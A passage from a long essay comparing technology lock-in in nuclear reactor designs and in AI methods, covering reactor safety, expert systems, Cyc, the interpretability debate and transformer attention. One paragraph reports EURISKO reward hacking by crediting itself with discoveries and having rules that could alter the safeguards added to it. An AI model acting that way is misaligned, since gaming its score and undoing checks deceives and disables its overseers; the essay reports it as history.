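Cowan's safety argument starts with a reactor losing its coolant. The chain reaction can stop within seconds, but the radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 percent of full power. If nothing removes that heat, the fuel melts.

Light water cores have a high power density, so they produce a lot of heat in a small space. Submarines need this, but it also makes the core heat up quickly if the water is lost. A gas-graphite core is much larger, and its tonnes of graphite heat up slowly. Its coolant is already a gas, so it cannot boil away. In a Candu, the moderator sits in a separate tank of water around the tubes and can absorb some of the heat.

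The other difference is that a light water reactor depends on a single steel pressure vessel, and no backup could cope if it burst. A Candu reactor has many pressure tubes, so if one breaks, the others still hold. The concrete vessel of a gas-graphite reactor is held in compression by many separate steel cables, and it can survive the failure of a few. The engineering argument is sound, but no power station has yet had a reactor vessel burst, and the accidents in light water reactors were failures of cooling.

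Cowan compared availability, the share of time that a plant can deliver power, using international records up to 1987. Heavy water came out ahead of light water, but the records do not adjust for differences in regulation. Light water does much better if each country counts equally, mostly because of very good results in Belgium and Sweden, but it remains behind heavy water. His cost comparison also favours heavy water. It relies on figures from Ontario Hydro, the utility that ran most of Canada's Candus, and the size of the advantage depends on how reliably a light water plant would have run under the same management.

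Cowan accepts that none of this proves light water inferior. He defines the superior technology as the one that would have given the greatest net benefit if it had been the one to survive, and nobody can observe that. The evidence for a workable alternative is still better here than with electric cars, because Canada backed heavy water for decades and got a fleet of commercial power stations that performed about as well as light water ones or better.

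However, the Soviet Union's own reactor programme also ended up building mainly pressurized water reactors, after trying a graphite design. This suggests that the technology had real merits and did not win only through American salesmanship. But Soviet engineers also needed reactors for submarines, so their choice was not a fully independent test of those merits.

### How a bad first trial can decide the matter

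In Arthur's model, a technology gains ground because it improves with use. Cowan added a second mechanism, learning about payoffs, which works even if nothing improves. Nobody knows at the start how good each design is, and people can find out only by building some. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates. The player pulls one arm at a time to get the largest total winnings, with later winnings counting for less. The arm that looks best offers the best expected return now, but the player can learn whether another arm is better only by pulling it.

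Suppose everybody knows that 52 percent of light water plants turn out well. A new design is equally likely to be good, with 70 percent of its plants turning out well, or poor, with 40 percent. Its first plant has a 55 percent chance of success, so a utility tries it. If that plant turns out badly, the probability that the design is good drops from a half to a third. A second plant would then have only a 50 percent chance of success, so the next utility goes back to light water. Nobody builds the new design after that, so no new evidence can correct the bad impression. Even a good design has a 30 percent chance of being abandoned this way after its first plant.

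A planner who cared about all future plants would try the design more often than a single utility would, because a good result would benefit every later plant. The utility would have less reason to persist, since it would pay for the trial and its competitors would share the knowledge. Even the planner, though, could reasonably give up on the better design after enough unlucky results.

Britain's AGRs show that persisting with a design can reveal strengths that were not apparent at first. They took far longer to build than planned and had a poor reputation by the late 1970s, but Cowan notes that from the mid-1980s they looked more reliable than other types. Britain nevertheless chose light water for its next station. Christopher Hinton, who led the country's early reactor programme, had warned a United Nations conference in the 1950s how much damage one failure can do. He recalled an early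 high-pressure steam engine whose boiler exploded, killing eight men and holding back the technology for many years.

The same thing could happen to an AI method that gives poor results in its first large trial. But most AI experiments cost far less than a power station, so a second trial is easier to fund, at least at small scale.

### What went wrong with the alternatives

A design that exists mainly on paper has an unfair advantage in these comparisons, because its practical problems have not yet appeared. One example is the molten salt reactor, in which the fuel is usually dissolved in hot liquid salt. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents*, a blog essay, argues that it was safer and more economical than light water, and that the industry and its regulators shut it out. Salt has the advantage of not needing high pressure, and it cannot cause a steam explosion. But the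 essay's claim that the technical problems of salt cooling are easily solved is too optimistic. Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a small molten salt reactor from 1965 to 1969. It never generated electricity, and engineers found that products of the nuclear reaction cracked the metal that held the salt. They had ideas for better alloys, but nobody has yet shown that such a reactor can run for decades as a power station.

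The designs that did reach commercial use have had their own problems. Candu's pressure tubes cost less than a large vessel but have been less durable, according to the World Nuclear Association. The weak point of gas-graphite reactors is the graphite, which can't be replaced. In its annual review, *Nuclear energy worldwide 2026* (2026), Germany's reactor safety institute, GRS, expects Britain's eight remaining AGRs to close by the end of this decade because their graphite is ageing. They will have run for a respectable 40 years or so, but more than twenty American reactors, all of them light water, have permission to run for 80.

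Light water also has a safety advantage. If the water in a pressurized water reactor turns to steam, it no longer slows the neutrons and the reaction dies down. The Soviet RBMK used graphite as its moderator and water as its coolant. When its water boiled, the graphite kept slowing neutrons while less water was left to absorb them, so the reaction could speed up. An RBMK exploded at Chernobyl in 1986. A Candu also keeps its moderator when it loses coolant, so it too depends on other systems to stop the reaction. Each design has its own dangers, and comparing them only on loss of cooling makes the alternatives to light water look better than they are.

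### Adding safety to light water reactors

The industry mostly responded to accidents by adding equipment to its existing design. Early critics saw a weakness in this approach, and the record partly supports them. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, part of the core melted despite several backup systems. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami knocked out both normal and emergency power, and three cores melted. Backups help little if one event can disable them all. But at Three Mile Island, the containment building, a thick shell around the reactor, contained nearly all the radioactive material.

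Later designs went further than extra backups. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) reviewed ten proposed reactors, using descriptions from their makers that it did not verify. One large pressurized water reactor had a power density 15 to 20 percent lower than before, which addresses one of Cowan's main criticisms. A new boiling water reactor had no large pipe openings below the core, so a broken pipe was less likely to drain it. Two medium-sized light water designs had passive cooling, which uses gravity, natural circulation and stored energy instead of pumps that need outside power. The gas-cooled and sodium-cooled designs in the review also had passive cooling, so passive cooling was no longer a reason to abandon water.

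The comparison is complicated by differences in reactor size. The gas-cooled reactor in the review produced 134 megawatts per unit and the sodium-cooled one 155, compared with about 600 for the passive light water designs and up to 1,350 for the conventional ones. Small reactors are easier to cool after a shutdown whatever the coolant, so some of the safety that people credit to a new coolant may come from the reactor's smaller size.

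Passive light water reactors are now in service. The two units that started up at Vogtle in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 use a larger version of one of the designs the Council reviewed. Some other new reactors have a "core catcher", a structure under the vessel to hold melted fuel, and companies are developing fuel that withstands higher temperatures.

It is hard to tell from experience how much all this has achieved. American utilities wanted new designs to suffer core damage less than once in 100,000 years of operation. The 350 light water reactors now in service have run for roughly 12,000 reactor-years, if their average age matches the world fleet's 33 years, and retired ones add a few thousand more. Four cores melted in that time, or one every few thousand reactor-years. The target is more than twenty times better. At the target rate, a fleet of 415 reactors would have one damaged core in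 about 240 years, so nobody can check it by waiting. The target figure comes from calculations about how equipment fails, which can miss events like the tsunami. The rival designs have even less operating experience.

Adding safety also took money and time. GRS reports that construction of France's new reactor at Flamanville, which has several duplicate safety systems, began in 2007 and was due to finish in 2012, but the reactor reached the grid only at the end of 2024. The safety systems account for only part of the delay. Switching to another design would have had its own costs, because licensing rules developed around light-water reactors. Lindberg points out in Nuclear Engineering International that accidents and cost overruns did not push utilities to other reactors. He expects that a loss of confidence in light water would end nuclear construction altogether before it led to a change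 of design.

The added features seem to have removed much of the safety argument for switching away from light water, but they were expensive. No study has compared the full cost of making light water safer with the cost of developing an alternative to the same standard. The AI counterpart of these features is interpretability work on existing networks. It appeals to developers for the same reason, because they can keep a system that works, but they will need a way to check whether it has succeeded without waiting for accidents.

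### Other designs in 2026

Light water reactors still far outnumber all other types. *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors*, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) database, lists 350 of them among 417 operating reactors, with about 90 percent of total operating capacity. It also lists 46 heavy water reactors, eight gas-graphite reactors, two fast reactors and one high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. The gap is not about to close, since the IAEA's *Under Construction Reactors* listed 57 light water units among 62 in December 2025. Four of the others were fast reactors and one was a heavy water reactor. WISE International (2026), an anti-nuclear campaign group, noted that no fast or molten salt reactor started up or began construction in 2025.

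Reactors with other coolants made more progress in 2026. The Japanese industry body JAIF (2026) reports that India's sodium-cooled fast breeder reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, on 6 April. It had been the only reactor in the world under continuous construction for more than ten years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). Russia is building a lead-cooled fast reactor. China already runs the world's only high-temperature gas-cooled power reactor, and the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* lists 6 November 2026 as the construction start for a 600-megawatt successor.

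The United States has tried to get around the licensing obstacle. In August 2025 its Department of Energy selected 11 advanced reactor projects for a pilot programme in which the department itself authorises the tests. Four small reactors reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline*, 2026), and one from the company Oklo followed in August (World Nuclear News, *US test reactors achieve milestones*, 2026). The Valar Atomics reactor, one of the four, uses fuel in tiny coated particles that can withstand very high temperatures. It has completed its zero-power tests, which produce almost no heat (Patel, *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical*, 2026). The fourth reactor, from Aalo Atomics, also reached criticality in a zero-power test (Department of Energy, 2026).

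These tests show that the reactors' basic physics works, which few engineers doubted. Only years of operation will show what the electricity costs and how often the plants break down. Earlier alternatives to water-cooled reactors lost out because of their costs and breakdowns.

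## From hand-written rules to networks trained on data

AI has already completely changed paradigms once. Until the late 1980s, most researchers worked with hand-written rules, but nearly all leading systems today are neural networks. Rules dominated the field for decades and were still replaced, so their history is evidence about how strong lock-in can be in AI. Many people also have rule-based systems in mind when they say that AI could have been easier to understand.

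### A rule and a trained unit

The hand-written approach is called symbolic AI because its programs work with symbols that stand for things in the world, such as "patient" or "fever". Its best-known products were expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as IF/THEN rules. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, a history of the field, describes the rules as a long-term memory, which an "inference engine" compares with the facts of the current case. The engine adds each conclusion to those facts so that other rules can use it.

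MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, used about 500 rules to diagnose bacterial infections. One rule applies when an organism tests negative with a dye called the Gram stain, is shaped like a rod, and grows without oxygen. MYCIN then assigns a strength of 0.6 to the conclusion that the organism is *Bacteroides*, a common gut bacterium. Suppose a doctor is certain of the stain result and the growth without oxygen but only 0.8 sure of the shape. MYCIN multiplies the lowest of the three values, 0.8, by 0.6, which gives 0.48. If another rule supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5, MYCIN adds half the difference between 0.48 and 1, which raises the total to 0.74.

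A doctor could ask MYCIN why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules involved. It also outscored five experts from Stanford's own medical faculty in a blind test in 1979. Eight specialists judged 65 percent of its treatment recommendations for meningitis acceptable, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 percent for the faculty experts.

Neural networks come from the rival approach, connectionism. A single unit of such a network can learn a cruder version of the *Bacteroides* rule. It has three inputs, one for each finding, which are 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is not. The unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above 2.5.

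The weights start at 0.5 for the stain, 1.5 for the shape and 1.5 for the oxygen. The first training case is a rod that grows without oxygen but has the wrong stain, so the right answer is "no". The total is 3, so the unit wrongly answers "yes". The training procedure subtracts 0.5 from the two weights that contributed, which leaves 0.5, 1 and 1. The next case is a real *Bacteroides* with all three findings. The total is 2.5, which isn't enough, so the procedure adds 0.5 to every weight. The unit now gets the first case wrong again, and another correction makes all three weights 1. From then on, any two findings add up to 2 and all three add up to 3, so the unit gives the right answer every time.

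No one programmed the unit to require all three findings. It is also easy to work out what the unit will do from its three weights of 1 and its threshold of 2.5. Networks become hard to read when they have millions of weights and when their units stand for things nobody has named.

### From the perceptron to backpropagation

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a trainable unit of this kind. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book, *Perceptrons*, that proved what such units cannot do. The standard example is a unit that should output "yes" when exactly one of two findings is present. If the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, then *a* and *b* must both be greater than *t*, because each finding alone must trigger the unit. With neither finding the total is 0 and the unit must not trigger, so *t* is at least 0. But then *a* + *b*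 is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit also outputs "yes" when both findings are present, whatever the choice of weights.

Two layers of units solve the problem easily. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and a third outputs "yes" if the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers would help, but nobody had a good way to train them, because when the final answer was wrong, it wasn't obvious which earlier weights had caused the error. Funding and interest moved further towards symbolic AI.

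Expert systems became a business in the 1980s. One of them, XCON, configured orders for the computer maker DEC and reportedly saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. But obtaining the rules could take years or even decades of collaboration between experts and programmers, according to *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*. Large rule sets were also brittle, because rules that looked sensible on their own often had unwanted effects when combined with many others.

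In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a procedure called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. It replaces the unit's sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The procedure runs an example through the network and measures the error in the output. It then works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule from calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces the idea back to 1963.

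After 1986, neural networks found some uses, such as reading cheques for banks in the 1990s, but most researchers preferred other ways of learning from data, which were easier to train and often worked better on the small data sets of the time. Networks therefore lost ground mainly to other statistical methods, while both were displacing hand-written rules.

### What data changed

Speech recognition was the first field to change. In the 1970s, a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek stopped trying to give the computer knowledge of grammar and began counting words. If a text contains "a pair of" 1,000 times and "a pair of shoes" 40 times, the chance that "shoes" comes next is about 4 percent. The computer combines such estimates with estimates of how likely each word is to produce the sound it received, then picks the most probable sentence.

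Counting needs a lot of text, and very little was in digital form. Xiaochang Li writes in *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future* (Issues in Science and Technology) that IBM had more digital text than anyone else because of a lawsuit. The US government pursued an antitrust case against the company from 1969 to 1982, and IBM had keypunch operators type up the testimony. This by-product of the case gave Jelinek's group around 100 million words. IBM also had unusually powerful computers.

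The same group then turned to translation, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in both English and French. Its statistical program compared the paired sentences to learn which words tend to correspond. In US government tests in the early 1990s, judges rated its English translations more fluent than those of Systran, a rule-based system developed over decades, but less faithful to the French.

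In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft measured how the amount of training data affected performance on a simple task, choosing between commonly confused words such as "then" and "than". Earlier researchers had usually trained their programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill trained several learning methods on up to a billion words, and all of them were still improving at that size. Adding more text helped more than using a better method, and they suggested that the field consider spending less on algorithms and more on collecting data.

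In "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google concluded that simple models with a lot of data generally do better than elaborate models with less. They explained that speech and translation had come first because people already transcribe speech and translate documents for their own purposes, which produces many examples, even though these tasks were no easier than others in language processing. This is good evidence that abundant data favours certain approaches, since the availability of data affected even which problems researchers solved first.

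Image recognition is a more complicated case. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented ImageNet, a collection of web photographs labelled by online workers that eventually contained about 14 million pictures. An annual contest used 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. Programs could make five guesses per picture, and the 2011 winner missed the right category 25.8 percent of the time. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network now known as AlexNet. It had 60 million weights, and they had trained it for about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the best entry from another team.

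AlexNet's rivals also trained on ImageNet, so the number of pictures alone cannot explain why it won. The team used extra ImageNet pictures for its best result, but its error was 16.4 percent with only the contest's pictures. The extra pictures therefore lowered the error by about one percentage point, and the network itself by nearly ten. But the network probably needed a large data set to gain that advantage, because a network with 60 million weights can memorise a small one.

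Machine translation changed a second time in 2016. Google relied on Systran for most languages until 2007, when it switched to its own statistical system, which looked up phrases in huge tables of possible translations. Engineers could at least inspect the entries in those tables. In 2014 researchers showed that a neural network could translate sentences. Google announced its own neural system in September 2016 and by November was using it between English and eight other languages. In the company's tests on fairly simple sentences, it made about 60 percent fewer errors than the phrase-based system.

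The dates below are approximate, since a field has no official day on which it changes its mind.

| Field | Change | First strong results | Leading systems had changed by | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Rules to statistics | Mid-1970s | Late 1980s | Over 10 years |
| Translation | Rules to statistics | 1990 | 2007 | 17 years |
| Speech | Statistics to networks | 2009 | 2012 | 3 years |
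| Images | Other methods to networks | 2012 | 2014 | 2 years |
| Translation | Statistics to networks | 2014 | 2016 | 2 years |

Moving from hand-written rules to statistical methods took much longer than moving from those methods to neural networks. Early statistical researchers had to wait for digital text and faster computers, and they had to persuade linguists that counting words was a respectable method. By the time networks arrived, the text, images, tests and data centres were already in place, so developers only had to replace the learning algorithm. This suggests that switching to a new AI method is much easier when it can learn from the same data and use the same tests and computers as the old one.

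Learning from data does not have to produce an opaque system. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* notes that a program can learn IF/THEN rules or a diagram of causes and effects from examples. Such methods are still common for data in tables, such as loan applications. They did much worse on raw images, sound and text, where a single pixel or letter means almost nothing until it is combined with many others.

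### Which way did the lock-in run?

Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available tools. Neural networks are her main example of an idea that lost at first but won later.

Her account begins with ordinary processors, which are good at carrying out complicated instructions one after another. Training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The calculations are simple, but there are an enormous number of them, and an ordinary processor spends much of its time moving the numbers in and out of memory. Symbolic AI didn't have this problem, and the main languages used for it, LISP and Prolog, suited logical rules but were awkward for networks. Until the mid-1990s, teachers expected AI students to master at least one of these languages. Hooker says that even several of the parallel computers of the 1980s, such as the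 Connection Machine, were designed with logic programs in mind. Engineers built special chips for neural networks, but without a consumer market nobody could afford to keep improving them.

Graphics processors ended the wait because they happen to be very good at doing many simple multiplications at once. According to Hooker, Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later other researchers solved the same problem with two processor cores and four graphics processors. Sales to gamers had funded the hardware's development, much as sales of electronic gadgets funded the development of the batteries later used in cars.

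The entrenched technology was symbolic AI, whose rules people could read. For at least two decades it had most of the funding, trained staff and suitable tools, which are the sources of increasing returns in Arthur's model. If it was locked in, the lock-in was not very strong, since statistical methods replaced it in speech recognition using ordinary computers without graphics processors.

Networks also probably would not have won much earlier in a fairer contest. Training AlexNet took very roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest supercomputers of the late 1980s, could do at most about 2.7 billion a second, so it would have needed around six years. It would also have had no ImageNet to learn from, because there was no web full of photographs. More investment in parallel chips might have brought the change forward by some years. But most of the delay after 1986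 seems to have come from a real shortage of data and computing power, just as a lack of electricity held back electric cars in some places.

In Arthur's model, the losing technology gets no more adopters, but connectionism always kept a few. Banks went on using neural networks, and from 2004 a small Canadian research programme supported Hinton and others while the approach was out of fashion. Continuing to develop an unpopular AI method costs little compared with an unpopular reactor design, which may be one reason the field could change so fast in 2012.

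Hooker is mainly concerned that the same mechanism now protects neural networks. Chip designers optimise for the multiplications that today's networks need. She reports that capsule networks, which were meant to improve how image recognition handles the way parts fit together in space, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips. When she wrote, a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so an approach that needs its own hardware has to attract that money before it has shown results. Research on language models has since narrowed further, around one architecture from 2017.

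This worry applies much more to other kinds of neural network than to rule-based systems. Ordinary processors are still available and are faster than ever, so if a rule-based system could compete with a language model, people could run it on the computers they already own. The largest rule-based system ever built runs on a laptop, so its fate is better evidence about rules than about hardware.

### Cyc, or rules at the scale of the world

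Computer scientist Doug Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984. He thought that expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense, and he proposed to write it all down. Lenat (1995) gives examples of what his staff entered, such as the facts that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, whereas half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave out such facts. Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of them, it would be able to learn the rest by reading books, and he hoped to reach that point by 1995.

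*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) shows how Cyc works out whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The relevant rules are that a daughter is one's child, that people love their children, that a first step is a significant achievement, that people are happy when someone they love achieves something, and that happy people smile. Cyc assumes for the sake of argument that the person is not smiling and combines the rules two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. If asked "Why?", it gives the steps that led to the contradiction. Each rule is true only by default, so the result is a good argument rather than a proof.

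For every conclusion, Cyc can list each rule it used and where the rule came from, a kind of interpretability that no large neural network offers. But the example has only six rules, while by 2023 Cyc had tens of millions of assertions, which had taken a team of about fifty people four decades. A reader who spent ten seconds on each of 30 million assertions would need more than forty working years to read them all once. Even then, the reader would not know what Cyc would conclude, because a single step of reasoning could produce tens of billions of new statements, according to Lenat and Marcus.

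Cyc's reasoning also became more complicated. In principle, one general procedure can draw every conclusion from a set of logical statements, but it was far too slow. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, added specialised reasoners for particular kinds of problem, growing from 20 in 1989 to more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat mentions in a footnote that the company had quietly turned off the general procedure about ten years earlier, after it failed to finish in time on more than a million queries in a row. The staff also had to divide the assertions into contexts, because some are true only in certain years, such as a statement about who is king of Sweden. By 2010 there were over 20,000 contexts, and a trained specialist could take several minutes to choose the right one for a new fact. Cyc's individual answers stayed readable as it grew, but probably no one person still understood the whole system.

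Cyc's results were modest for its size. In March 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Lenat considered Cyc ready for use. It had paying customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, where it helped researchers find suitable patients in medical records. But Cycorp never published a systematic evaluation, and outsiders rarely got to work with the full system. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram called it a "magnificent experiment" but admitted he had never managed to use it. In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu counts 30 million rules and $200 million spent, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

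It is hard to tell from Cyc's budget whether the project was underfunded. Its $200 million was about seventeen times the $12 million that Hooker cites as the estimated cost of training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, though the GPT-3 figure leaves out salaries and failed experiments. But it was small compared with what companies have since spent on neural networks. Cyc's rate of improvement is a better clue. Its cost per assertion was about $5 for the two decades up to 2010 and fell to about 70 cents after 2015, which may partly reflect easier material. That progress was real but far too slow for a system that still needed people to check every entry.

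The underlying obstacle was that Cyc could not learn from ordinary text. Turning an English sentence into logic requires common sense, which Cyc was supposed to get by reading. In a 2006 test, Cycorp's software gathered facts from the web automatically, and human reviewers judged only about half of them correct. The billions of pages that came online during Cyc's lifetime were of little use to it, but they made language models possible. This fits the conjecture's first claim very well, but it counts against the fourth, that the alternative could have reached similar capability, because more money would not obviously have enabled Cyc to learn from text.

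Lenat's supporters still see a role for rule-based reasoning. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus does not expect Cyc to replace language models but insists that somebody must still get machines to represent and reason about common sense. Lenat and Marcus proposed a hybrid in which a language model translates text into logic and a system like Cyc checks the reasoning. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) continues the rule-based work and suggests that Cyc had little influence partly because it was closed. If so, Cyc's failure is weaker evidence against rules in general than it seems, and nobody has repeated the project in the open.

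Readable rules do not guarantee good behaviour either. Before Cyc, Lenat had written a program called EURISKO, which could invent new rules and rated each one by how much it contributed to discoveries. One rule it invented soon had nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat could not see why at first, but after watching closely he found that whenever the program made a valuable discovery, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers. Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. EURISKO's rules could also change any safeguard he added, so he had to put part of the code where they could not modify it. He could find the cause because he could read the rule, but reading it did not help him predict the problem.

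### The dispute over "giant inscrutable matrices"

A neural network's weights are usually stored in very large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, popularized the phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" among people who worry about AI safety. The implied criticism is that developers chose a method whose products nobody can understand and should have looked for a better one.

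The engineering argument behind this is that people make complex things secure by restricting the methods of construction from the start, not by building with arbitrary methods and trying to secure the result later. A programmer who writes clean code in a suitable language can often prove that it has certain properties, but proving the same about an unknown program from the internet may be hopeless. No procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop running, yet it is easy to write programs that certainly will. On this view, developers should look for training methods that can only produce well-behaved systems, whatever form those take.

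Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues against the idea that symbolic systems are easier to interpret than networks. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet and slippery. The labels make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them, and the diagram would behave the same way with random strings in place of "rain" and "sprinkler". To interpret a system, someone has to establish what its parts correspond to in the world, and a label shows only what the programmer had in mind. Wentworth adds that networks may even be the lucky outcome, because nobody is tempted to believe that they understand them.

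This argument is right about systems that learn their own parts. It is less convincing for Cyc, where people wrote each rule and tied its terms to thousands of others. If somebody erased the labels, a patient reader could probably recover many of them from the pattern of rules, although nobody seems to have tried. A reviewer of Wentworth's essay also objected that a model with 5 unlabelled numbers is easier to understand than one with 5,000 that does the same job, but that nobody will understand a model with a trillion or a quadrillion. The reviewer expected a symbolic or probabilistic system to have billions of unlabelled parts if it ever became as capable as people.

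The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) goes further in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, arguing that a more readable alternative probably does not exist. The essay observes that every intelligent animal thinks with many simple connected units, and that human engineers had no success with anything else. Among such systems, digital networks are the easiest to study. Biological neurons fire at irregular times, and even reading the strength of one connection is difficult, whereas a researcher can copy a digital network and inspect every number in it. The essay also lists cases where people had worked out how parts of a network function or deliberately changed a network, for example to make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

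*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues that large language models are hard to understand because of what they model, not because they are made of matrices. Human writing covers a vast range of real and imagined things, so any model that predicts it as well as GPT-4 did must contain an equally rich picture of the world, and would be hard to understand whatever its form. Cyc supports this to some extent, since it grew to tens of millions of assertions and 1,100 reasoners without getting near GPT-4's level. The argument from animals is weaker, because they all inherited their neurons from distant common ancestors and so are not many independent cases, and because evolution could not have produced written rules instead.

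A mathematical result points the same way. Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, cites a theorem by Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, about programs that predict sequences. For any such program, there is a sequence that always does the opposite of what the program predicts next. Generating this sequence takes only a few lines of code beyond the program itself, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the program. A program that can learn all sequences up to a certain complexity must therefore be about that complex itself, so no short, elegant program can predict everything.

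Legg's theorem is about complexity, and something complex can still be readable. A telephone directory is complex in this sense because nobody can compress it into a short formula, but anyone can look up a number in it. The theorem also concerns every possible sequence, including ones built to defeat the predictor, and the real world may be easier to predict than those.

Wyeth concludes that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible but would not stay readable, because it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. The programs that train today's networks are also quite simple, but they produce complex networks. A short starting program would therefore not make a system much safer by itself.

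In a reply to Wyeth, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes asked what the readable alternative would be. If the source code contains facts such as "tyres are usually black", it will be immensely long, because there are many kinds of tyre and some are muddy. Otherwise, the code must describe a way of learning such facts. That code may be short and clear, but the code that trained GPT-3 was too.

Byrnes put the question to a wider group in August 2025. One answer was that people could have hoped for a learning method that stores its concepts in a known format, so that even a system with a billion concepts would keep them in recognisable places. Another was that only the goals need to be readable. An advanced system will know many things that people don't, and this may be acceptable if people can check what it is trying to achieve. But a goal such as "protect people" has to refer to the system's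 own concept of a person, so somebody must find that concept among everything else the system has learned and make sure that it matches the human one. Language models also do not keep their goals and their knowledge in separate places.

A third participant doubted that developers had ever had a choice. Images and sounds reach a computer as large collections of numbers, and the computer has to weigh many uncertain pieces of evidence and answer with probabilities. The participant argued that any program that does this well will look much like a network of matrices. Someone else replied that "inevitable" was the wrong word, since people could agree to use a less effective method if the more effective one is likely to kill them. The capability they gave up for safety would be an alignment tax. Its size depends on how well the safer method works, and for hand-written rules it would have been very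 large.

The two camps also disagree about how much understanding a system would help make it safe. One reply to Wyeth points out that a well-understood design can rule out particular failures. For example, a system whose probabilities stay within fixed limits cannot be swayed by a tiny chance of an astronomically large reward. But the same reply warns that people who understand a dangerous system may only learn how it will harm them. Another reply notes that understanding how a system works also makes it easier to build a more powerful one.

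There is strong evidence that hand-written rules don't lead to general ability, so they are a poor candidate for the safer path that AI research missed. Some other learning method might still have produced more readable results, though Yudkowsky's side has not shown that one exists. 1a3orn's prediction that every equally capable model would be just as hard to understand is also untested, because only networks have reached this level. A proper test would compare two equally capable systems, one of them built under restrictions, by having people predict what each will do in new situations without relying on the labels. Researchers could start now with small models and narrow tasks.

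## The transformer and its rivals

Hand-written rules and neural networks differ so much that it is hard to compare them fairly. It is easier to compare one neural network design with another. Most large language models use an architecture called the transformer, which eight researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Several rival designs learn from the same text and run on the same chips, so researchers can test them side by side. If the transformer is locked in, we would expect developers to keep using it even where a rival would serve them better.

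### How attention works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and must use context to interpret each one. In "The cat slept because it was tired", for example, it must connect "it" with "cat". The transformer does this with a mechanism called attention.

For each token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. To interpret "it", the layer multiplies the query of "it" by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. A high score means the earlier token is relevant. The layer then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the scores are 2 for "cat", 1 for "slept" and 0 for "because", leaving out the other words. The weights are then about 67, 24 and 9 percent,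 and the layer's output for "it" is the weighted average of the three tokens' values. Each layer of a large model does this many times in parallel, with different queries and keys, in units called heads.

Attention takes a lot of computation because it compares every token with all the tokens before it. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons per head, and a text of 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. This hardly matters for short texts, where most of the computation happens in the rest of the network and grows only in proportion to length. But AI agents that write software or search the web now work through hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a million tokens take about 500 billion comparisons per head. The model also has to store the keys and values of the whole text while it writes.

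### The rival designs

Before 2017, the leading language systems were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size set of numbers, called its state, which is its only record of the earlier text. Its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and its memory use doesn't grow at all. However, details from early in the text tend to fade, and older recurrent networks had to process each training text in order. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits graphics processors much better, so it also won what Hooker calls the hardware lottery.

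Newer recurrent designs can train in parallel too. In linear attention, the state is a table of numbers. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives the update rule of a simple version as

S(new) = γ × S(old) + v × k,

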